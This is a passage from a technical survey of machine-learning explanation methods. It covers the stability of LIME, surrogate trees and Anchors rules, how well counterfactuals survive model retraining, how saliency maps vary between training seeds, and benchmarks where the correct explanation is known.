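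They trace the problem to LIME's distance weights. With the default width of σ = 0.25, an altered image with m patches switched off gets a weight of e^(−16m). If the original image has 20 patches, a typical altered image has ten of them off and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so it has practically no influence. Only about one altered image in 50,000 has fewer than two patches off. LIME also applies a penalty that pulls all the coefficients towards zero. When the weights are this small, the penalty dominates, so the coefficients end up close to zero and their order depends largely on chance.

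GLIME builds the weights into the sampling by drawing nearby inputs more often and counting every sample equally. Tan and colleagues report that two versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples. One version still switches patches on and off, and its stability at the default width may mean very little. Under the published formula, each patch stays on with a probability of about 0.9999999, so a run of 400 samples would almost certainly consist of 400 copies of the original photograph. Repeated runs would then agree because they had changed nothing. The other version adds Gaussian noise to the features, so its samples differ from the original. Its stability is better evidence, although it measures the effect of small changes, not of removing patches.

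A wider neighbourhood also makes LIME's explanations vary less between runs, but each explanation then describes a larger region. Tan and colleagues mention DLIME, a deterministic variant that replaces random samples with a group of similar training records. Its explanations don't change from run to run, but the records may be too far from the input to show how the model behaves near it.

### Surrogate trees and rule lists

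A surrogate tree depends on the artificial inputs used to fit it. With the lender who looks only at debt, having a second credit card matches the decision for 98 per cent of applicants. In a random sample of 50 applicants, there is a 36 per cent chance that the card matches every decision. When it does, the card fits the sample as well as debt, and a program that breaks ties at random will choose the card half the time. About 18 per cent of runs would therefore produce a tree that uses a feature the lender ignores. With 1,000 applicants, this would almost never happen.

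Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, generate artificial inputs for the model to label, so their sample, unlike a set of real records, can be as large as they want. Before adding a split to the tree, their program estimates how likely a fresh sample is to produce a different split. If the risk is too high, the program generates more inputs and tests again. Early splits matter most because every split below depends on them.

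They tried this on a random forest trained on simulated data with five features. For each limit on how many artificial inputs the program could use per split, they built 100 trees to explain the same forest. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million. At the lowest limit, 10,000, the trees already agreed with the forest on about 95 per cent of predictions, and raising the limit hardly improved this. A fidelity score, which measures this agreement, would therefore not have revealed that different runs gave different explanations.

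Real data also required large samples. The researchers explained a forest that diagnosed severe depression from an 88-question survey of 836 people. Even with up to 500,000 artificial inputs per split, the most common tree appeared in only 86 of 100 runs.

A later method compares whole explanations instead of single splits. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measure how well each candidate explanation matches the model on n artificial inputs. To be reasonably sure that another sample would pick the same winner over a particular rival, they need

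n > 2Z²σ² / d²,

where d is the difference between the two candidates' average errors, σ is the standard deviation of that difference from input to input, and Z depends on the acceptable risk (1.64 for a risk of 5 per cent). If σ is 0.3, a difference of 0.01 requires about 4,900 inputs, while a difference of 0.001 requires about 490,000. Near-ties are therefore expensive to settle.

The method was tested on random forests trained on two sets of medical records, with every explanation repeated 100 times while the forest stayed unchanged. The explanations were decision trees up to three tests deep and falling rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules that begin with the cases at highest risk. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared.

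| Explanation | Data | With 1,000 inputs | With as many as the test requires, up to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Mammograms | 44% | 100% |
| Decision tree | Breast cancer | 11% | 94% |
| Falling rule list | Mammograms | 21% | 94% |
| Falling rule list | Breast cancer | 33% | 100% |

Rules read off a surrogate can be almost perfectly repeatable, but only with larger samples than researchers often use. Two trees counted as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, even if their thresholds differed. On the breast cancer data, the extra inputs no longer helped when trees could be up to seven tests deep, because too many different trees fitted the forest about equally well.

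For comparison, the researchers ran S-LIME, a version of LIME that adds samples until its choice of features is steady. On the mammogram data, the top three features were the same in all 100 runs, but the most common ordering of the top five appeared in only 55, compared with 93 on the breast cancer data. Both figures are lower than those for the stabilised trees and rule lists, though only slightly on the breast cancer data. The most common tree from the 2018 method appeared in 80 runs on the mammogram data but only 14 on the breast cancer data, so using rules doesn't by itself make explanations stable.

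A repeatable tree can still be a poor explanation. If two trees fit almost equally well, a large sample identifies the slightly better one, and the reader never learns about the other. Zhou and colleagues add that repeatability matters less if the tree replaces the model. The tree then makes the decisions, even if chance helped shape it.

### When the lender retrains

A counterfactual explanation can become invalid if the model is retrained before someone acts on it. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) gives the example of a bank that advises a rejected applicant to increase her savings by a certain amount. While she saves, the bank retrains its model, the decision boundary moves slightly, and the bank rejects her again.

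To measure this risk, one has to decide which models might replace the current one. If Q is a probability distribution over possible new models, the robustness of a counterfactual x′ is

R(x′) = Pr[f(x′) is the promised prediction], with f drawn at random from Q.

In practice, researchers train a collection of new models and count how many still give the promised prediction.

Suppose the lender in the loan example keeps the score income − debt² but moves the approval threshold from 0 to a random value between −0.2 and 0.2. The refused applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 1.5. If she reduces her debt to 1.41, her score is 0.012, and the new model has a 53 per cent chance of approving her. At a debt of 1.35, the chance is 94 per cent. At 1.34, approval is certain, but this requires her to reduce her debt by 0.16 instead of 0.09.

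A counterfactual right at the model's decision threshold has about an even chance of surviving retraining, because the threshold is as likely to fall as to rise. Methods that look for the smallest possible change put their counterfactuals there.

### Eight methods and eight kinds of change

Researchers have usually tested their robust counterfactual methods on model changes they chose themselves. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, therefore tested eight methods on the same changed models. They used four data sets: breast tumour measurements, diabetes records, wine quality ratings, and credit applications (HELOC). For each data set, they trained five small neural networks from different random starting weights and made 200 changed versions of each network, or 1,000 per data set.

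Each original network had eight kinds of changed versions, with 25 of each. The last column gives the average share of test predictions that differed from the original network's.

| Kind of change | What the researchers did | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | retrained on records redrawn at random from the training data, with repeats | 4.9% |
| Architecture | changed the number or width of the layers | 4.7% |
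| New initialisation | retrained from different random starting weights | 4.6% |
| Label update | flipped 1 to 10 per cent of the training labels | 3.7% |
| Training configuration | changed settings such as the learning rate | 3.1% |
| Data addition | added new training records | 2.2% |
| Data deletion | removed 1 to 10 per cent of the training records | 1.9% |
| Bounded parameter change | moved every weight by a small random amount | 1.0% |

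Two of the methods make no attempt to prepare for a new model. One is Wachter's search, and the other returns the nearest training example with the wanted prediction. The other six prepare in different ways:

- ROAR-LIME imitates the network with a linear function from LIME and looks for a counterfactual that stays valid when that function's coefficients shift in the worst direction.
- RBR samples inputs near the boundary, describes the two classes there as clusters, and guards against shifts in the clusters.
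- RobX adds random noise to a candidate 1,000 times. If the network's probability for the wanted class is too low or too variable, RobX moves the candidate towards a training example that passes this test.
- BetaRCE trains 32 extra networks on redrawn data and searches until it is statistically confident that at least 90 per cent of such networks would accept the candidate.
- RNCE checks that a candidate stays valid for every possible change of at most 0.005 in each weight.
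- APΔS checks it against a large number of random weight changes.

Each method generated counterfactuals using the original network, either alone or with extra models that the researchers kept out of the test. The researchers then ran the same counterfactuals through all the changed networks. In the table, the first number is the percentage that stayed valid, averaged over the eight kinds of change. The second is the distance from the original input, calculated by dividing each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation and averaging across features. Only counterfactuals that were valid for the original network are included.

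| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8 / 1.16 | 58.6 / 0.45 | 60.2 / 0.31 | 52.1 / 0.44 |
| APΔS | 58.5 / 0.69 | 83.5 / 0.28 | 95.7 / 0.24 | 94.7 / 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1 / 1.10 | 81.7 / 0.54 | 76.5 / 0.33 | 66.8 / 0.49 |
| Nearest training example | 94.8 / 1.55 | 85.9 / 1.20 | 82.0 / 0.72 | 83.1 / 0.86 |
| ROAR-LIME | 94.9 / 1.23 | 93.2 / 1.31 | 93.1 / 0.41 | 92.7 / 0.48 |
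| BetaRCE | 97.0 / 1.86 | 99.3 / 1.13 | 97.1 / 0.53 | 97.8 / 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5 / 1.57 | 97.9 / 1.34 | 98.9 / 0.86 | 99.2 / 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9 / 1.92 | 100.0 / 1.36 | 99.9 / 0.80 | 100.0 / 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0 / 2.62 | 100.0 / 2.32 | 100.0 / 1.30 | 100.0 / 1.37 |

These averages combine very different results for different kinds of change. On Breast Cancer, 96 per cent of Wachter's counterfactuals survived bounded parameter changes, but only 50 per cent survived a new initialisation. For APΔS, 94 per cent survived parameter changes, 11 per cent a new initialisation and 16 per cent a new architecture. RBR ranged from 62 per cent for bootstrap retraining to 98 per cent for parameter changes. The best methods varied much less. BetaRCE stayed above 91 per cent for every data set and kind of change, RNCE never fell below 95 per cent, and RobX never fell below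 99.4 per cent.

A survival rate of 11 per cent is far worse than the even chance in the loan example. APΔS made the smallest changes of all the methods, and the Breast Cancer data have 30 features. The APΔS counterfactuals probably relied on quirks of one network, much as adversarial perturbations do, and networks trained from other starting weights don't share those quirks.

APΔS may also have scored low on Breast Cancer partly because it was set up for a very small update. The method requires an estimate of how far the weights are likely to move, which the researchers got by briefly updating the network on a reserve of new records. Breast Cancer had only 57 such records, enough for eight training steps that each moved a weight by roughly 0.001, so the estimate was about 0.0075. On HELOC, where the reserve had 829 records, the estimate was nearly 0.05, and APΔS did far better.

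RobX's reliability comes with larger changes to the input. With the balanced setting, its counterfactuals were between 1.7 and 3 times as far from the original input as Wachter's. The strict setting added another 36 to 71 per cent to the distance, although reliability had almost no room to improve. Distance alone doesn't determine robustness, however. On Wine Quality, APΔS made smaller changes than Wachter's search, and its counterfactuals survived far more often.

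Survival rates can also make a method look better than it is, because they leave out requests for which it failed to produce a valid counterfactual. On Wine Quality, only 72.8 per cent of ROAR-LIME's counterfactuals were valid for the original network. When those failures are counted, only 67.8 per cent of requests led to a counterfactual that survived, a lower share than with the nearest training example. APΔS ran out of time on 9.6 per cent of the Breast Cancer requests, and counting these as failures lowers its survival rate there from 58.5 to 53.1 per cent.

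The benchmark is good evidence that a robustness score means little unless the researcher specifies the kind of change tested. It is weaker evidence about real lenders, because all the new training records came from the same data sets as the old ones, so nothing in the test resembles a recession or a new group of customers. The original tests of ROAR and RBR used data that had shifted in this way, and both methods might score better if the benchmark used such data too. The tumour data are also an odd choice for testing advice, because patients cannot choose to change the size of their cell nuclei.

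### What a formal guarantee covers

Several methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't cover retraining. APΔS tests a candidate counterfactual against 1,378 random weight changes and accepts it only if it stays valid every time. If fewer than 99.5 per cent of such changes left it valid, its chance of passing would be less than 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or 0.1 per cent. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to random weight changes of a chosen size in a network with the same architecture. On the Breast Cancer dataset, a separate check certified 85.9 per cent of the requests, which doesn't conflict with the 11 per cent survival rate for new initialisations.

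The size of a weight change is also a poor measure of how much a network's behaviour changes. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the network's weights but not its outputs. When Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated the size of the change from independently initialised networks, it was more than 80 times larger on the Breast Cancer dataset. They then ran APΔS with this estimate on 15 requests, and it found no counterfactuals.

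Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, describe the possible change in another way. They use a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of all the networks in that distribution. Their method, PSCE, looks for a counterfactual with a high average probability for the wanted class, at least 1 − δ, and little disagreement among the networks. When new data change the distribution over weights from p₁ to p₂, the new probability for the wanted class is at least

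(1 − δ) − 2√(½ KL(p₂ ‖ p₁)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The idea behind the bound is that both models average the same set of networks with different weightings. If the weightings are similar, the averages must be too.

In one example, a model trained on 95 per cent of the Breast Cancer data gave a counterfactual a probability of 0.9977. Adding another 1 per cent of the data produced a divergence of 0.00033, so the probability could fall by at most 0.026, to 0.972. It actually rose to 0.9981. This update was tiny; for a counterfactual starting at 0.95, the lower bound on the probability falls below one half once the divergence exceeds about 0.1, roughly 300 times that in the example.

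Nobody can calculate the divergence before the update. Afterwards, the lender can run the counterfactual through the new model and get an exact answer. The bound would help an applicant in advance only if the lender promised to keep its updates small.

Kostrzewa and colleagues note that most methods with formal guarantees consider only changes to the weights. BetaRCE is an exception because its user decides which retrained models to sample. Its guarantee covers only the kind of retraining sampled.

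### Saliency maps from retrained networks

Researchers usually test saliency maps differently, by training a second network, making a new map for the same input, and comparing the two maps.

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared saliency maps from two networks that differed only in their random seed. Both networks predicted how long a jet engine would last, using simulated sensor readings from NASA's C-MAPSS data. For 40 engines, the average rank correlation between the two networks' maps was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion, which sets a small patch of readings to zero and records the change in the prediction. With the same network and slight noise added to the readings, the correlation was 0.98 for both methods. A map can therefore be very stable under slight noise and still depend heavily on the seed used in training. The study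 compared only one pair of networks, so the exact correlations may not be typical.

Agreement was lower on medical images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compares maps from two networks of the same design, both trained to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The comparison used SSIM, which gives identical maps a score of 1. Scores ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image. On a second set of X-rays, with signs of pneumonia, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.84. Agreement was usually even lower between networks of different designs.

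Arun and colleagues compared these scores with those of networks trained to mark the diseased area directly, which reached 0.98 on the first set and 0.80 on the second. This is a hard standard for a saliency map, because networks trained on the same doctors' outlines share a target, while nothing in an ordinary classifier's training makes it use the same pixels as another classifier. XRAI's high score is also less impressive than it looks. A method that ignored the weights altogether would agree perfectly across retrained networks, and XRAI's maps changed too little when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

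*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, trained networks on five different portions of its eye photographs. For two of the four network designs, the median correlations between maps were generally between 0 and 0.25. The other two designs had higher correlations, so the consistency of the maps depends on the network design as well as the explanation method.

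Some of the disagreement in such studies may come from inputs on which the networks make different predictions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, avoid this by comparing maps only where two networks predict the same class. The Rashomon effect is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. They trained three sets of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights in the first, only the order of the training data in the second, and only dropout, which switches off random units during training, in the third. They compared maps from the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP. On tabular data, the most important features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied. On images, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effect.

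Coarser explanations tend to survive retraining better. Afifi trained each delivery-routing network from four different seeds. Two versions of a network agreed on the most important stop only about half the time, but they agreed on the most important broad group of features 63 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the network. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, a 2025 paper, notes that individual maps can vary with the training seed but finds that its statistics, which compare how whole regions rank across models, stay stable.

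None of this shows that the maps are wrong. If one lender's model refuses people with high debts, another's refuses people with a second credit card, and the two agree on 98 per cent of applicants, correct maps of the two models will still have nothing in common. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found on 24 data sets that SHAP can attribute identical predictions to different features when the models are of different types, such as trees and linear models.

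### Rules from retrained models

Direct evidence about rules is scarce. Both papers on surrogate trees keep the model fixed and leave retraining to future work. Zhou and colleagues explain that more artificial inputs can't remove the variation from retraining, because it comes from the limited data used to train the model.

If the old and new models disagree on a share D of all inputs, a surrogate tree for the old model can lose at most D in fidelity. In the benchmark above, D averaged 4.6 per cent for new initialisations, so at that level a tree with 95 per cent fidelity keeps at least 90.4 per cent. A rule that covers a share c of all inputs can lose at most D/c in precision, because the disagreements might all fall in the region it covers. For the same D, a rule that had no exceptions under the old model is guaranteed at least 90.8 per cent precision under the new one if it covers half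 of all inputs, but only 69 per cent if it covers 15 per cent, like the loan applicant's rule. D gives no guarantee for a counterfactual, because a counterfactual concerns a single input.

These are worst cases. In the loan example, the rule "debt at least 1.42 and income at most 2, so refused" stays exact if the lender raises the approval threshold. If the lender lowers it by 0.2, the rule's precision is still 99.5 per cent, because most of the people it covers are far from the boundary. The counterfactual with a debt of 1.41 remains valid under only about half of the possible changes. Moving the threshold doesn't affect the gradient of the score.

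This doesn't mean a retrained model is likely to produce the same rule. A new surrogate tree might test different features, even though the old tree still predicts most of the new model's decisions. No experiment described here measures how often that happens.

### A description or a promise

The published figures for counterfactuals and saliency maps measure different things. Kostrzewa and Zięba check whether an old counterfactual still holds for the new model, while the saliency studies generate a new map and check how closely it resembles the old one. A survival rate of 99.4 per cent for RobX and a correlation of 0.63 for integrated gradients therefore can't show which is more reliable.

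Counterfactuals would look worse in the test used for maps. A new initialisation invalidated half of Wachter's counterfactuals on Breast Cancer, so a new search would have had to return a different counterfactual in each of those cases, and would often have done so in the others too. A researcher could put maps through the test used for counterfactuals by keeping the linear function that a gradient describes and measuring its local loss on the new model. This would be a fairer comparison because the same measurement works for rules, but none of these studies includes it.

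Whether an explanation needs to hold for a retrained model also depends on its use. "You would have been approved with a debt of 1.41" describes the model that refused the applicant. It remains true after the lender retrains, and it is what she needs to contest the decision. "Reduce your debt to 1.41 and you will be approved" is a promise about a later decision, possibly by another model, so it has to hold for that model too.

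A saliency map usually comes with no such promise, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two networks need not have the same explanation. But a maintenance engineer who uses a map to decide which part of an engine to inspect wants to learn about the engine, not the network. If two equally accurate networks point to different sensors, at least one of the maps is a poor guide to the fault, even if both describe their networks correctly. People can also use a rule as a forecast, as when someone reads that people with her debt and income are refused and decides not to apply next year.

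Adding a safety margin to a counterfactual makes it more likely to hold after the model changes, but less informative about the current model. In the loan example, a debt of 1.34 would be accepted under every threshold, but an applicant who sees only that number may think 1.40 is too high, even though the current lender would accept it. An explanation could give both numbers, one for the decision already made and one with a margin for future changes. A lender could also honor the recommendation without any special method by approving applicants who make the change within an agreed period, whatever the new model predicts.

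## Tests where the right answer is known

An explanation can be wrong even if it stays the same on every run and after retraining. Most of the tests so far can't detect this directly, because nobody knows the right explanation of a large network. Researchers have found three ways to know the right explanation. They can train a model to follow a reason they wrote down, explain a model simple enough for a person to read, or use a logic program to check a claim about a model against every possible input.

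### Models built to follow a known reason

An explanation can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reason, as the surrogate based on second credit cards did. Guidotti (2021) raises this objection in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, although he helped develop LORE, and much of LORE's reputation comes from its fidelity scores. The paper proposes generating artificial classifiers that are transparent by design, so that a tester can compare each explanation with the actual reason for the decision.

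Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, test language models in a similar way. They generated random decision trees and trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters, to follow them. Each input describes a case with ten fields, such as the price, colour and mileage of a car, and the model answers yes or no. Its tree uses between one and four of the fields. The test is whether an explanation helps someone to predict the model's other answers:

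1. GPT-5.1, a much larger language model, receives the small model's answers to ten random cases. It may also receive the output of one explanation method for the same cases.
2. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule that it infers from this material.
3. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other cases. The score is the share of the small model's answers that it predicts correctly.

An explanation method can look useful in such a test even though asking the model would have revealed the rule. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained the models under three conditions. Some models learned only to answer. Others learned to add a true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to add a false reason, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. To get a reason, the tester begins the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue.

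Zhong and colleagues prove that the most accuracy an explanation method can add is

√(I/2),

where I is the information that its output gives about the model's answers beyond the ten examples and the stated reason. If a true reason already reveals the rule, I is close to zero and no method can add much.

The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly, averaged over trees of all sizes.

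| Information added to the ten answers | No reason given | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient map | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP, or relevance patching, scores the fields with a modified gradient calculation. The last three methods use the network's internal activity. The logit lens treats the middle layers as if they were the final output, sparse autoencoders split the activity into features with short descriptions, and circuit tracing follows the influence of such features through the layers.

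When the model gave no reason or a false one, the gradient map and RelP beat the baseline of ten answers alone by about 3 to 5 points. None of the last three methods beat the baseline by more than half a point in any condition, and circuit tracing was up to 2.3 points worse. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the smaller gains would mean little on their own. But every method used the same cases from the same models, and the gradient map and RelP beat the baseline in all three conditions.

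The models' reasons were rules, so Pando also compares rules with saliency maps. A true rule was more useful than a gradient map, but a false rule was worse than no explanation. True rules might have scored even higher if Zhong and colleagues had not cut each reason off after ten tokens (words or parts of words), which is probably too few to state three or four conditions.

The gradient-based methods were much better at finding the right fields than the accuracy figures suggest. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields in each inferred rule with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong fields. When no reason was stated, F1 was 78.4 per cent for RelP, 73.6 for the gradient map and 61.6 for the ten answers alone. For trees with four fields, RelP led by 22.7 points, but accuracy was between 57 and 61 per cent with every method. A saliency map can show which fields matter, such as risk, but not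 the thresholds applied to them, such as 70.

The other methods failed because they mostly reflected what was in the input rather than what decided the answer. In one scenario, after allowing for the field's identity and value, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores and 19 per cent in the gradient's. For the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder methods, the figure was about 2 per cent or less. The field's identity accounted for almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores.

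These models are far simpler than those an auditor would face. They are small, their inputs name every relevant field, and their rules are short. The ten cases are also random, whereas a real auditor could choose informative ones. The accuracy score depends partly on how well GPT-5.1 uses each method's output. Zhong and colleagues consider the failures more informative than the successes, because a method that doesn't help here is unlikely to help with harder models.

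### Models simple enough to read

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, took the correct answers from the model's own formula. In logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a prediction is

w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

so the contribution of feature i is wᵢxᵢ. Naive Bayes, another simple classifier, also adds up one term per feature. Each term is the logarithm of how much more common the feature's value is in one class than in the other.

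They compared these contributions with the scores from LIME, SHAP and LPI on 20 tabular data sets. LPI, or local permutation importance, replaces one feature's value with values from other records and averages the change in the output. Their main measure of accuracy was the rank correlation between the true and estimated scores, ignoring signs. They also reported the local Lipschitz estimate, which is low when an explanation is stable.

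| Method | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Instability, logistic regression | Instability, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.17 | 2.62 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| LPI | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

LPI was the most accurate by this measure. Two other measures compare the values of the scores and not just their order. LIME, the least stable method, was the most accurate on both, although it led LPI by less than 0.005 on one of them. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that accuracy and stability are separate properties that researchers should test separately.

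The true scores also vary. If a feature has a weight of 2, its contribution changes by 2 whenever the feature changes by 1.

Some of the results behind these averages were very poor. SHAP's scores had a correlation of −0.30 with the true scores for logistic regression on insurance data, and LIME's had a correlation of −0.26 for naive Bayes on spam emails. Accuracy also varied widely between records in the same data set.

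The answer key also has a problem, because wᵢxᵢ depends on where zero is. Suppose a lender's log odds of approval are income − 2 × debt, and an applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 1.5. The answer key scores her income and debt as (2, −3). LPI instead replaces her values with those of other applicants, whose average income is 2 and average debt is 1. Replacing her income makes no difference on average, and replacing her debt raises the log odds by 1, so LPI returns (0, 1). Both answers are correct, but the answer key uses zero as its baseline and LPI uses the other applicants.

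For any logistic regression, LPI returns wᵢ × (average of feature i − xᵢ). If the average is zero, this equals the true score with the sign reversed, and the rank correlation ignores signs. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled every numerical feature to an average of zero, which probably helps explain LPI's good result, which they found surprising and did not explain. Exact SHAP values based on the same records would have the same magnitudes as LPI's, so SHAP's lower accuracy presumably comes from estimating the values instead of computing them exactly, or from the records it used for comparison.

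When they rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 instead, the accuracy of LPI for logistic regression fell from 0.55 to 0.17 and that of LIME from 0.50 to 0.15, while SHAP stayed at 0.40. The models predicted about as well as before. At least part of the change must come from the "true" scores themselves, because moving zero to the bottom of each feature's range changes every one of them. Kindermans and colleagues found the same weakness in gradient × input, which for logistic regression gives exactly these "true" scores.

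Researchers can also use a transparent model to check the tests themselves. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) use a decision tree, whose correct explanations can be read directly, to evaluate fidelity measures that disagree with one another. A measure that gives these correct explanations a low score must be faulty.

### Anchors on simple text classifiers

Two studies applied Anchors to classifiers that only check whether certain words are present. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), LIME found all the words that such a classifier used, but Anchors behaved unexpectedly when words were repeated. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) explained this behavior.

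To estimate a rule's precision on a text, the standard Anchors software keeps the words in the rule and replaces each of the others with a blank half the time. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and a review contains "good" once and "very" m times. If the rule is just "good", the prediction changes only when all m copies of "very" disappear, so the precision is

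1 − (1/2)ᵐ.

With four copies of "very", the shorter rule's precision is 0.94, just below the usual target of 0.95, so Anchors has to include "very". With five copies, the precision is 0.97 and Anchors can leave the word out. Lopardo and colleagues ran the software 100 times on each version of a review and found that "very" usually disappeared from the rule when they added the fifth copy. A reader would conclude from the shorter rule that "good" is enough for a positive review, but the classifier would not label "The food is good" as positive. LIME avoids this problem because it removes all copies of a word at once.

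The standard Anchors software can also produce a rule containing a word that the classifier ignores. Lopardo and colleagues set the weight of the word "indie" to zero in a logistic regression model and ran Anchors 100 times on a review containing it. Four of the resulting rules included "indie". They prove that this can't happen if the program examines every possible rule and chooses the most precise of the shortest acceptable ones, since an ignored word adds length but no precision. The standard program doesn't examine every rule, and when the classifier is very confident, so many short rules reach the precision target that the choice among them is largely random.

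Some of their results are more favourable to Anchors. If a classifier predicts "positive" for any review that contains "good", or both "not" and "bad", and a review contains all three words, an exhaustive search returns only "good". This is the shortest sufficient rule, but it omits "not" and "bad", which the classifier also uses.

Lopardo and colleagues also found that rules and gradients often pick out the same words. For neural networks trained on three sets of reviews, they compared each anchor with the same number of words chosen by the gradient, with extra weight for rare words. The average Jaccard overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76, rising to between 0.68 and 0.83 for predictions with a confidence below 0.75. On these networks, a rule's choice of words can't be much more reliable than a gradient map's, because the two are often the same.

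### Checking a rule against every possible input

A program can sometimes prove that a rule has no exceptions. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) translates a boosted-tree model into logical constraints and uses a solver to search for an exception, meaning an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists.

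They illustrate this with a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, so reptile". A toad also satisfies the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Two of the four conditions, "no hair" and "no teeth", concern features the model doesn't use.

To build a correct rule, the program starts with all the animal's features and tries removing them one at a time, keeping a feature only if the prediction could change without it. For the pit viper, it kept "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". Any animal with these six features scores at least −0.0445 for reptile and at most −0.0537 for each of the other six classes, so the model always predicts "reptile".

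Ignatiev and colleagues checked the explanations for every distinct record in five data sets, using a larger model for each data set. They interpreted LIME's ranking to mean that the top-ranked features were sufficient. They also supplied LIME with the number of features in a correct explanation, which gave it an advantage over Anchors.

| Data | Anchors rules with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, correct rule |
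|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Released prisoners | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German Credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On four of the five data sets, at least 80% of the rules had an exception. This is damaging if people read "so refused" as a guarantee, but Anchors rules are only meant to have high precision. A rule would count in the second column if it had a single exception among a million possible inputs, even if that input described a person who couldn't exist.

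A fairer check is to count the exceptions to each rule. In the same year, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues calculated the precision of Anchors' rules by counting possible inputs instead of sampling them (*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*). They used small neural networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, because these are easy to translate into logic. For 300 inputs from each of three data sets, Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The table shows the average gap between this reported precision and the lower, counted precision. "Nearby" inputs satisfy the rule and differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

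| Data | Shortfall, all inputs | Shortfall, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Released prisoners | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |

A rule that Anchors reported as 99 per cent precise on the census data was therefore right for about 65 per cent of all possible inputs and 79 per cent of nearby ones. These percentages rest on approximate counts. The counting program guarantees only that each count is probably within a factor of 1.8 of the true value. That guarantee alone would be too loose to support these figures, but in practice the program's errors are around 4 per cent.

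Some of the shortfall probably arises because the count gives every combination of features the same weight, while Anchors draws its samples from the data, where some combinations are much more common than others. The shortfall therefore doesn't prove that Anchors miscalculated. In the original loan example, the rule "debt at least 1.42, so refused" has a precision of 0.74 when all incomes from 0 to 4 are equally common. If nine applicants in ten earned 2 or less, the rule would be right for 95 per cent of applicants, but a count of all combinations would still give 0.74. A user who sees a precision of 0.99 needs to know which population it refers to, and the rule doesn't include that information.

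*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* compares the rules Anchors returns with known minimal rules, using synthetic data whose important features depend strongly on one another. Anchors' rules tended to be much longer than necessary. For one input from the same experiments, SHAP gave a substantial score to a feature that the prediction didn't need.

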